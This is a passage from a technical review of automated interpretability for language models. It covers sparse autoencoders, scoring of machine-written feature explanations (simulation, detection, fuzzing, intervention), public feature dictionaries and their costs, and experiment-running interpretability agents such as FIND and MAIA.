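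$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. $W_e$ is the encoder's matrix of weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constants that the network also learns. There are usually more features than entries in $\mathbf{x}$. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

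$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most activations to zero. Every direction has length 1, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the vector as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small, because 4.95 times the third direction gives a total loss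 of 0.4975, compared with 0.5 for the exact reconstruction. Later designs reduce this shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of these designs.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but it doesn't measure whether people can interpret those features. Researchers therefore needed a separate way to judge a dictionary of thousands of unnamed features, and they turned to OpenAI's simulation score. OpenAI had used the score mainly to judge explanations, but researchers now used it as evidence about which parts of a network were worth explaining.

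### Comparing learned features with other directions

Hoagy Cunningham's interim report, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, shows that the score could mislead when used to compare learned features with alternatives. Cunningham trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The learned features scored no higher than the stream's default axes on OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, but they scored higher on both kinds of excerpt when Cunningham scored each kind separately.

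This happened because some of the default axes stay highly active throughout an excerpt, such as one full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" lets the simulator distinguish that excerpt from a random one, which is enough for a good score on the mixture.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared 150 learned features per layer with the default axes, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, the learned features scored far higher than all the alternatives, even on the mixed excerpts. By layer 4 they matched ICA, and in the last layer there was hardly any improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on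 the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

Even in the early layers, the scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary included "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" (0.55), "legal terms and court case references" (0.19) and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11).

This comparison also left it unclear whether neurons had been the problem, because the axes of the residual stream aren't neurons. In the feed-forward layers, which do contain neurons, many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to explain. The scores also didn't test superposition directly. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger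 ones, so a high score didn't depend on finding more concepts than dimensions.

Interventions provided evidence that the model used the features. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on the same text with another name in place of Bob, then copied some of the feature activations into the original run. They needed to copy fewer learned features than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other name. In another test, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

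The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced the residual stream in layer 2 with its reconstruction, the model became considerably worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

### Anthropic's comparison with neurons

Bricken and colleagues directly compared neurons with learned features in October 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096 features, excluding 460 that never or almost never activated.

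The team trusted human judgement more than any automated score, so one member, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The rubric gave up to 14 points for Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it rests on one rater, who was also an author.

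Automated tests agreed. Anthropic's model Claude wrote explanations from examples across the activation range and predicted activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used each explanation to judge which tokens the feature or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, when guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's method had no such test. (Claude had seen the ten most favoured tokens when it wrote the explanation, but the test used others.)

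Bricken and colleagues ran tests closer to the Stanford audit on a few features chosen because they were easy to check. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron had more than one example of Arabic among its top 20, so someone who studied only neurons would have missed this feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with those of the Arabic feature at 0.91.

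To see how much the scores depended on what the model had learned, the team shuffled the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new autoencoder on the scrambled model. On the test of predicted activations, the scrambled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "nature", which made them trivial to explain. But Claude's guesses about favoured tokens were no better than chance for the scrambled model, and Jermyn also rated the real model's features higher. A feature can therefore get a high simulation score just because it is simple. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a later study found similar scores for trained and randomised models in several settings.

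The scores again depended on the choice of text. Half of the test examples came from text that activated the feature, a far larger share than in ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how common they were in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while neurons were less affected. The features activate so rarely that nearly all of the weight fell on text where they were inactive, and even a few false predictions of activation there sharply lowered the score.

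The number of features to find was also uncertain. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. Each is easy to explain, but how finely a dictionary divides the model's concepts seems to depend on its size. The 4,096 features recovered 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provided. Bricken and colleagues consider this kind of figure an overestimate, and say a transformer trained from scratch with a small feed-forward layer could do similarly well.

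These figures measure how much of the layer the features capture. To measure how much the explanations capture, one could apply something like OpenAI's ablation scoring to all the features at once. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text.

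## Explaining millions of features cheaply, 2024

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers analysed a dictionary of 4,096 features. By May 2024 they had one with 34 million. No team of people could label that many, and OpenAI's method of simulating activations token by token cost too much to use on more than a small sample. That summer EleutherAI published a cheaper approach, in which a language model uses an explanation to predict only whether a text activates the feature. EleutherAI estimated that this cut the cost of explaining a feature and scoring the explanation from about 13 cents to as little as a tenth of a cent.

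### Dictionaries with millions of features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Features that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens were considered dead. These made up 2% of the smallest autoencoder and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

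Each feature that the paper discusses at length took people a lot of effort to interpret. For example, one feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a typo in ordinary English, so the researchers concluded that it represented many kinds of error in code. When they forced it to a high value on a correct program, Claude produced an error message.

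Models wrote or checked explanations for only samples of the features. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one being studied, explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. It also rated how well text fitted an explanation that people had proposed, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For four features with simple meanings, text that strongly activated the feature nearly always matched the explanation, while text that weakly activated it matched less well. The ratings don't test whether text that fits the explanation reliably activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure without a fair way of generating such text.

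*Scaling Monosemanticity* also used machine-written explanations to find concepts missing from a dictionary. The researchers gave Claude the name of a concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain each one. A person then judged whether any of the explanations specifically described the concept. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. With 12 million live features, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared roughly once in every 12 million tokens of training text. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Labelling that many features would be even harder, and the researchers left open how to explore them.

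### OpenAI tries explanations without English

A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activations. With some other changes to training, only 7% of the features were dead.

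The dictionary still lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

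Gao and colleagues also wanted to know whether the features had simple explanations. They objected that OpenAI's simulation score rewards explanations that are too broad. One feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. Catching such mistakes requires running the simulator on a lot of text where the feature is inactive, which was extremely expensive with GPT-4.

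So for this test the researchers replaced English explanations with an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that describes a feature as a set of word patterns. N2G starts from a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces each token in turn with a blank. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard. A feature that activates on "to" in "We work from Monday to" might get the pattern "from [anything] to". The program builds its patterns from up to 16 activating texts and tests them on another 16. Checking a pattern doesn't require a language model, which made it practical to measure both precision and recall. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 on one feature, but only 0.06 and 0.05 on another.

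They then asked how well a model would work if it could use only what the explanations captured. For each feature in a GPT-2 dictionary, they replaced the real activation $a$ with the value $s$ that N2G predicted, rescaled by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which is the factor that brings the predictions closest to the real values on average. The decoder turned these values back into a residual stream, and GPT-2 continued from there. This is the whole-dictionary test that Bricken and colleagues had priced at $12,500 or more for a single text. The patterns preserved more of GPT-2's ability to predict text than one could explain with pairs of adjacent tokens alone, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better.

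This is a stricter standard than a good average score on a sample of features, because explanations that leave out most of what the model does will lower the result. But N2G can only describe very simple patterns. It cannot express "sarcasm", for example, so a poor result could mean that the feature is hard to explain or that N2G's language is too limited. Gao and colleagues hoped someone would find a more expressive method that still took little compute.

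### Public dictionaries and their labels

Few researchers outside large companies could afford to train such dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave this as their reason for releasing a large set, *Gemma Scope*, in August 2024. It covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (Neuronpedia, *Llama Scope*).

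Neuronpedia has a page for every feature, with an explanation, the texts that activate it and a way to steer the model with it. Visitors can search the explanations for a word, so they can look for a concept without knowing which feature represents it. One Llama Scope feature has the explanation "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote at the request of a bot. A reader can't tell from this explanation whether the feature responds to most biographies or only to a few people. The page shows "No Scores", so the reader also has no number to indicate how far to trust the explanation.

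The examples are also limited by the amount of text they come from. For another Llama Scope dictionary, Neuronpedia drew them from 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would have only about three examples. By 2026, Neuronpedia also listed dictionaries for newer open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

EleutherAI's researchers supplied many of the labels for Gemma Scope. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) released machine-written explanations for several Gemma Scope dictionaries and for two sets of dictionaries that EleutherAI had trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

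| Dictionaries | Subject model | Features in each dictionary | Who wrote the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | People for the features discussed at length, Claude for samples |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million | N2G, tested on smaller GPT-2 dictionaries |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | About 16,000 and 131,000 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and about 131,000 | GPT-4o mini, in the entry quoted above |
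| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | About 262,000 | Llama 3.1 70B |

### EleutherAI's pipeline

EleutherAI released the first version of its software in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues described a fuller version that October. The program runs the subject model on 10 million tokens of web text and records when each feature is active. An explainer model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, then reads 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. The prompt marks the active tokens in the text and lists their strengths afterwards, much like the clearer prompt that Lee and colleagues tried in 2023. The explainer can't detect patterns that span longer passages. The program also gives little information about rare features, and in one large Gemma Scope dictionary, 15% of the features never activated in the sample.

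The main change was in scoring. Paulo and colleagues argue that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what an explanation has to get right is when the feature is active at all, and much less depends on how active it is. They therefore treat the explanation as a classifier, and score how well a second language model, the judge, can use it to separate activating from non-activating text. They do this in four ways:

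- **Detection.** The judge reads five excerpts at a time and says which of them activate the feature. It gives one answer per excerpt, whereas a simulator has to give a number for every token.
- **Fuzzing.** The excerpts have some tokens marked, sometimes the ones on which the feature is active and sometimes others. The judge says whether the marks are correct. This tests whether the explanation picks out the right words as well as the right kind of text.
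- **Surprisal.** The judge doesn't answer a question. The program measures how much easier the excerpt is to predict when the explanation comes before it.
- **Embedding.** A small model turns the explanation and each excerpt into vectors, as a search engine might, and the program measures how similar they are.

For surprisal, the value of an explanation $\mathbf{z}$ on an excerpt $\mathbf{x}$ is

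$$\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{z}})$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ is the uninformative explanation "Various unrelated sentences". If the explanation is "American football positions", it should make a report about a tight end more predictable and do little for a recipe. The score is the probability that a random activating excerpt gets a higher value than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Embedding uses the same calculation with similarity in place of predictability.

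### What a label costs

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that its pipeline could process 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.57 cents per feature). Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 (13 cents per feature).

Most of the saving came from scoring. To score five excerpts, simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing used 778 and 12. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this came to $96,000 per million features for simulation and $2,540 for detection. Writing the explanations cost another $3,400.

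At these prices, the published figure of $8,500 for 1.5 million features covers little checking. One explanation and one batch of five excerpts per feature would cost 1.5 × ($3,400 + $2,540) = $8,910. EleutherAI's own detection experiments used 70 excerpts per feature, or 14 batches, which would bring the total with Claude to about $58,000. Simulation on the same number of excerpts would still cost far more.

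Paulo and colleagues later gave prices for scoring on 100 excerpts. With Llama 3.1 70B, detection cost 0.59 cents per feature. Simulation cost 3.6 cents if the simulator predicted every token in a single pass, but this requires probabilities that many commercial models don't give users. Predicting one token at a time cost 18.7 cents. They estimated that writing an explanation cost only 0.02 cents. Checking an explanation by detection therefore cost about 30 times as much as writing it, which may be why catalogues contain so many explanations without scores.

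### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all the scores for 800 explanations of Gemma 2 features. They also had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale, according to how well each described particular excerpts. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order in which two scores place the explanations:

| Score | Cost per feature, 100 excerpts | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
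|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.68 cents | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.59 cents | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.05 cents | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | 3.6 cents | 1 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing is a good substitute for simulation by these figures, because it agreed with human raters at least as well for a fifth of the price. Detection agreed with them about as well as simulation did, but it clearly measures something else. The human ratings also have a weakness, since someone judging whether an explanation fits one excerpt may not notice that it would fit many others too.

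Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. Llama explained one feature as verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise the right verbs when they were marked. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every English sentence contains such a verb, so the explanation did not help the judge choose between whole excerpts.

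Fuzzing had looked less promising in the first release. EleutherAI reported that the judge failed to recognise wrongly marked excerpts, possibly because the task was too hard. Fuzzing and detection scores were also uncorrelated for explanations written from random examples, whereas the later study found a correlation of 0.73 between the two scores.

### Showing the whole range of activations

Cheaper scoring let EleutherAI test how best to write explanations. The most useful result concerned which examples to show the explainer model. In 2023, OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the examples that activated a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this method with drawing examples at random from all the activating text, and with drawing equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. They then scored each explanation on 100 activating excerpts from the whole range and 100 excerpts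 on which the feature was inactive.

Explanations written from the top examples had a median score of 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.72 on detection, against 0.77 and 0.74 for those written from the whole range. Some individual features showed larger differences, in both directions. From its top examples, one feature seemed to represent buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The whole range showed that it also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the broader explanation raised its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature responded to food and leftovers. The explainer identified this from the top examples, scoring 0.89 on detection, but from random examples across the whole range it wrote an explanation about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54.

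Explanations from top examples were generally better at ruling out inactive text but worse at covering weak activations. A study that also scored its explanations on top examples would miss the second problem.

Other changes made little difference. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help, and giving it 60 examples was no better than giving it 40. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a person all had median fuzzing scores of 0.75 or 0.76. The person's explanations did better on simulation, scoring 0.36 against about 0.30 for the two models. There was therefore no sign that a stronger explainer alone would raise the detection and fuzzing scores much.

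### Features against neurons, again

Paulo and colleagues also found features much easier to explain than neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, features learned from the residual stream had a median detection score of 0.83, while neurons scored 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for random explanations. In Gemma 2 9B, features scored 0.74 and neurons 0.59. Neurons scored lower even though the researchers had made the task easier for them by counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. As with simulation, a high score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for models that were never trained.

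In the same month, Transluce, a new independent research lab, published a much more favourable result for neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations, because this model's neurons can have both. One neuron, for example, had its highest activations on mentions of the east or west coast and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

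Transluce kept simulation but reduced the computation it required. It fine-tuned (trained further) an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to read a description and a text and output all the activations at once. The model had learned the task from examples, so it didn't need OpenAI's long prompt, which took a lot of computation to process. Transluce used this simulator to choose among many candidate descriptions. For one neuron, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

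The explainer improved by learning from its own best answers:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, in both directions.
2. The simulator scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the winners.
3. The fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the model, and the simulator again picked the best.

The original GPT-4o mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match what the fine-tuned version achieved with 50.

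On 100 random neurons, the machine-written descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions and might have favoured them, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama model as the simulator. The scores fell to 0.38 for the machine-written descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

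The whole project cost about $21,100, or 4.6 cents per neuron. This paid for 50 candidates per neuron, which makes the price look high next to EleutherAI's. Simulating each candidate on 25 texts cost about 0.02 cents, while detection with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about 0.15 cents for the same number of shorter excerpts. So the high cost of token-by-token prediction came from using a large general-purpose model with a long prompt, not from the method itself.

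Neurons in almost the same model scored 0.61 in one study and barely beat chance in the other, probably because the studies used different kinds of text. Of the 25 texts that Choi and colleagues at Transluce used to score a description, 20 were top-activating examples, whereas Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI tested the whole range of activations. A neuron can have a clear pattern at its strongest activations and no apparent pattern below them. Choi and colleagues also kept the best of 25 candidate descriptions, while EleutherAI's program wrote only one. They acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover a neuron's full behaviour, and the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations. They chose neurons partly to avoid training a sparse autoencoder, and they found the descriptions useful for tracing particular errors in the model.

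### Explaining what a feature does to the output

Some features look meaningless if one examines only the text that activates them. In the July release, EleutherAI described a feature in Pythia, a small language model, that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found a pattern only when given the tokens the feature made more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself". But detection couldn't score the explanation "this feature promotes gendered pronouns", because that explanation doesn't specify which texts activate the feature.

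Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring for such cases. The explainer sees ten short prompts and, for each one, the tokens whose probabilities rise most when the program strengthens the feature. It writes a short explanation such as "numbers". The subject model then continues other prompts for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A judge reads each continuation, and the program records how probable the judge finds the explanation as a description of it. The score is

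$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{g})\big]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a prompt, $\mathbf{i}$ a continuation with the feature strengthened, $\mathbf{g}$ a normal one and $\mathbf{z}$ the explanation. If the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that prompt contributes ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.39.

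A very strong intervention could make any feature look easy to explain by forcing the model to repeat one word. The researchers therefore adjusted each intervention to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. At equal strength, learned features scored higher than random directions, and real explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features.

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 made the model write about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its input. A low detection score can therefore mean that the explanation describes what activates the feature when it should describe the feature's effect on the output. This matters for steering models, since Huang and colleagues had found in 2023 that explanations based on activating text were a poor guide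 to what neurons do.

### What the cheaper scores leave out

A judge that only sorts texts by whether they activate a feature does not predict how strongly the feature activates. If a feature responds strongly to days of the week and weakly to months, the explanation "days and months" can get a perfect detection score, and adding which response is stronger would not improve it. Paulo and colleagues consider this a small loss because features are so rarely active. The loss is probably larger for neurons, which are active much more often.

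The fuzzing judge also doesn't have to find the active tokens itself. Llama's explanation of one feature, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell marked links from marked words that weren't links, which was easy. The simulator had to predict which parts of the link would activate the feature, and the explanation didn't contain that information.

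Simulated activations could also be put back into the model to see whether it still worked, as in OpenAI's ablation score and the N2G test. Detection gives one yes or no for a whole excerpt, so it produces no activation values to put back. A dictionary could therefore have excellent detection scores without anyone knowing how much of the model's behaviour its explanations account for.

Like simulation, the new scores rarely catch explanations that are too broad, because they rely on random inactive excerpts. EleutherAI tried taking inactive excerpts from features with similar directions, which would make the test harder, but hadn't yet accounted for similar features being active on the same text. In another experiment, it asked a model to write ten texts to fit each explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the texts didn't activate the feature.

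Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also makes explanations look more precise than they are. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and one excerpt in a thousand activates the feature. Out of 100,000 ordinary excerpts, the judge would pick 90 of the 100 that activate it, but would also pick 9,990 of the others. The detection score would be 0.9, yet fewer than 1% of the excerpts the judge picked would activate the feature.

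*Automating interpretability with agents*, a late 2025 project by Parkhamchuk and Payne, found that explanations from EleutherAI's software failed 38% of the time. Some were factually wrong or hard for people to read, and others misidentified features that are better explained by their effect on the output.

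## Agents that run their own experiments, 2023 to 2026

EleutherAI's program showed an explainer a fixed set of examples and asked for one explanation. A wrong explanation might get a low score, but no later step corrected it. OpenAI had gone a little further in 2023 by having GPT-4 revise explanations after testing counterexamples. Such revision is the main procedure of an interpretability agent, a language model with tools that forms hypotheses about a neuron, a feature or a whole model, runs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the results. Tamar Rott Shaham, who co-led two early projects on such agents, contrasts them with methods that "merely label or visualize data in a one-shot process" in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*.

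### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, which makes it hard to tell how good an agent is. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, got around this by writing over 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew. About half took numbers as input and most of the rest changed strings of letters, for example by reversing a word. Others imitated parts of a language model. An "entity" function, for instance, behaves much like a neuron that responds to one concept. It takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1. To build these functions, the researchers asked Vicuna-13B, a small language model, whether the word was related to a hidden concept (1) or not (0), and computed

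$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gave to the two answers.

The agent, GPT-4, could run a function on any inputs it chose but couldn't see how the function worked. In one case the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six everyday words, of which "car" scored 0.98 and the others almost 0. Next it tried some emotions along with "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), and guessed that the function had to do with transport. In the third round "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost 0. After a last round with "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54), "helicopter" and a few others, GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, though the low score for "train" was a sign that the concept was limited to road vehicles.

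GPT-4 could also misread the results of a good experiment. It tested one numeric function at every whole number from −50 to 50, and the output fell from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 0.76 at an input of 8. In its final description, GPT-4 placed this drop between inputs of −6 and 0.

For numeric functions, the agent had to write code that reproduced the function. If $f$ is the true function and $g$ the agent's version, the researchers counted the attempt as a success when

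$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions. For descriptions in words, the score was how often a second language model could use them to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would score about 33%. By this measure GPT-4 scored 82% on string functions but 56% on entity functions. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed exceptions that affected a small share of inputs, such as one region being excluded from a function that otherwise gives each country's capital.

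They also tried a one-pass method, in which GPT-4 saw the function's outputs on ten fixed inputs and had to describe it without any experiments. The table includes "relation" functions, which look up facts such as a country's capital:

| What GPT-4 could use | Entity functions | Relation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 56% | 78% |
| Ten fixed inputs | 89% | 74% |
| Ten fixed inputs, then experiments | 89% | 92% |

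The one-pass method did far better than the agent on entity functions because the agent tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. People had chosen two of the one-pass method's ten fixed inputs to fit the concept, which revealed part of the answer. But top-activating examples provide a similar hint about real neurons, so the practical lesson was to start from examples and experiment afterwards.

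### MAIA's tools and how it uses them

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an agent for image networks that works this way. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and a library of Python functions. One function runs a neuron on any set of images and returns its activations, with the most active regions highlighted. The others are MAIA's tools:

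- **Finding images.** This returns the 15 images from a standard collection that activate the neuron most.
- **Generating images.** Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws whatever MAIA describes.
- **Editing images.** A second image model changes one thing in a picture and tries to leave the rest alone.
- **Describing images.** A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know MAIA's hypotheses, describes the highlighted regions or says what several images have in common.
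- **The experiment log.** MAIA records the results it wants to keep, and can't refer back to any others.

The prompt tells MAIA to list several hypotheses, write a program that tests them, look at the results, update the list and repeat. MAIA often starts by finding the top-activating images. For one neuron, it then generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the neuron responds to bow ties in general or only in one setting. MAIA can also test this hypothesis by editing an image. If it replaces the bow tie with a plain shirt and the activation drops, the bow tie was probably responsible. It can also test images that few photo collections would contain, such as a horse with antelope horns. When it is confident, it writes a description of the neuron and a short label.

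These experiments change the input, so they can show what activates a neuron but not what the network does with the activation. Atkinson and Feucht criticize both MAIA and OpenAI's 2023 method for this limitation.

### Testing MAIA's descriptions

MAIA described 100 neurons in each of three networks. The researchers compared its descriptions with those of MILAN, the 2022 captioning method, and with those of eight interpretability researchers, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. The human experts typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones. The test had three steps:

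1. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images.
2. The researchers pooled all 42 prompts. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least.
3. DALL-E 3, a newer image generator, drew the images, and the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them.

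Pooling makes it easier to catch incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may choose a prompt about dogs as an unrelated example, and the neuron will activate on it. This works only if one of the other descriptions mentions dogs.

The table gives the average activation on the images that were supposed to activate the neuron. It includes CLIP-Dissect, which labels neurons with words from a list in a single pass:

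| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts (a quarter of the neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is much less clear. CLIP-Dissect had a slightly larger gap between matching and unrelated images on ResNet-152 (2.23 against 2.17) and CLIP (1.81 against 1.66). MAIA was far ahead on DINO, but almost all of its lead came from 25 neurons in one layer. For naming what activates a neuron, then, MAIA's experiments often gained little over CLIP-Dissect, a one-pass method that can label whole layers in minutes.

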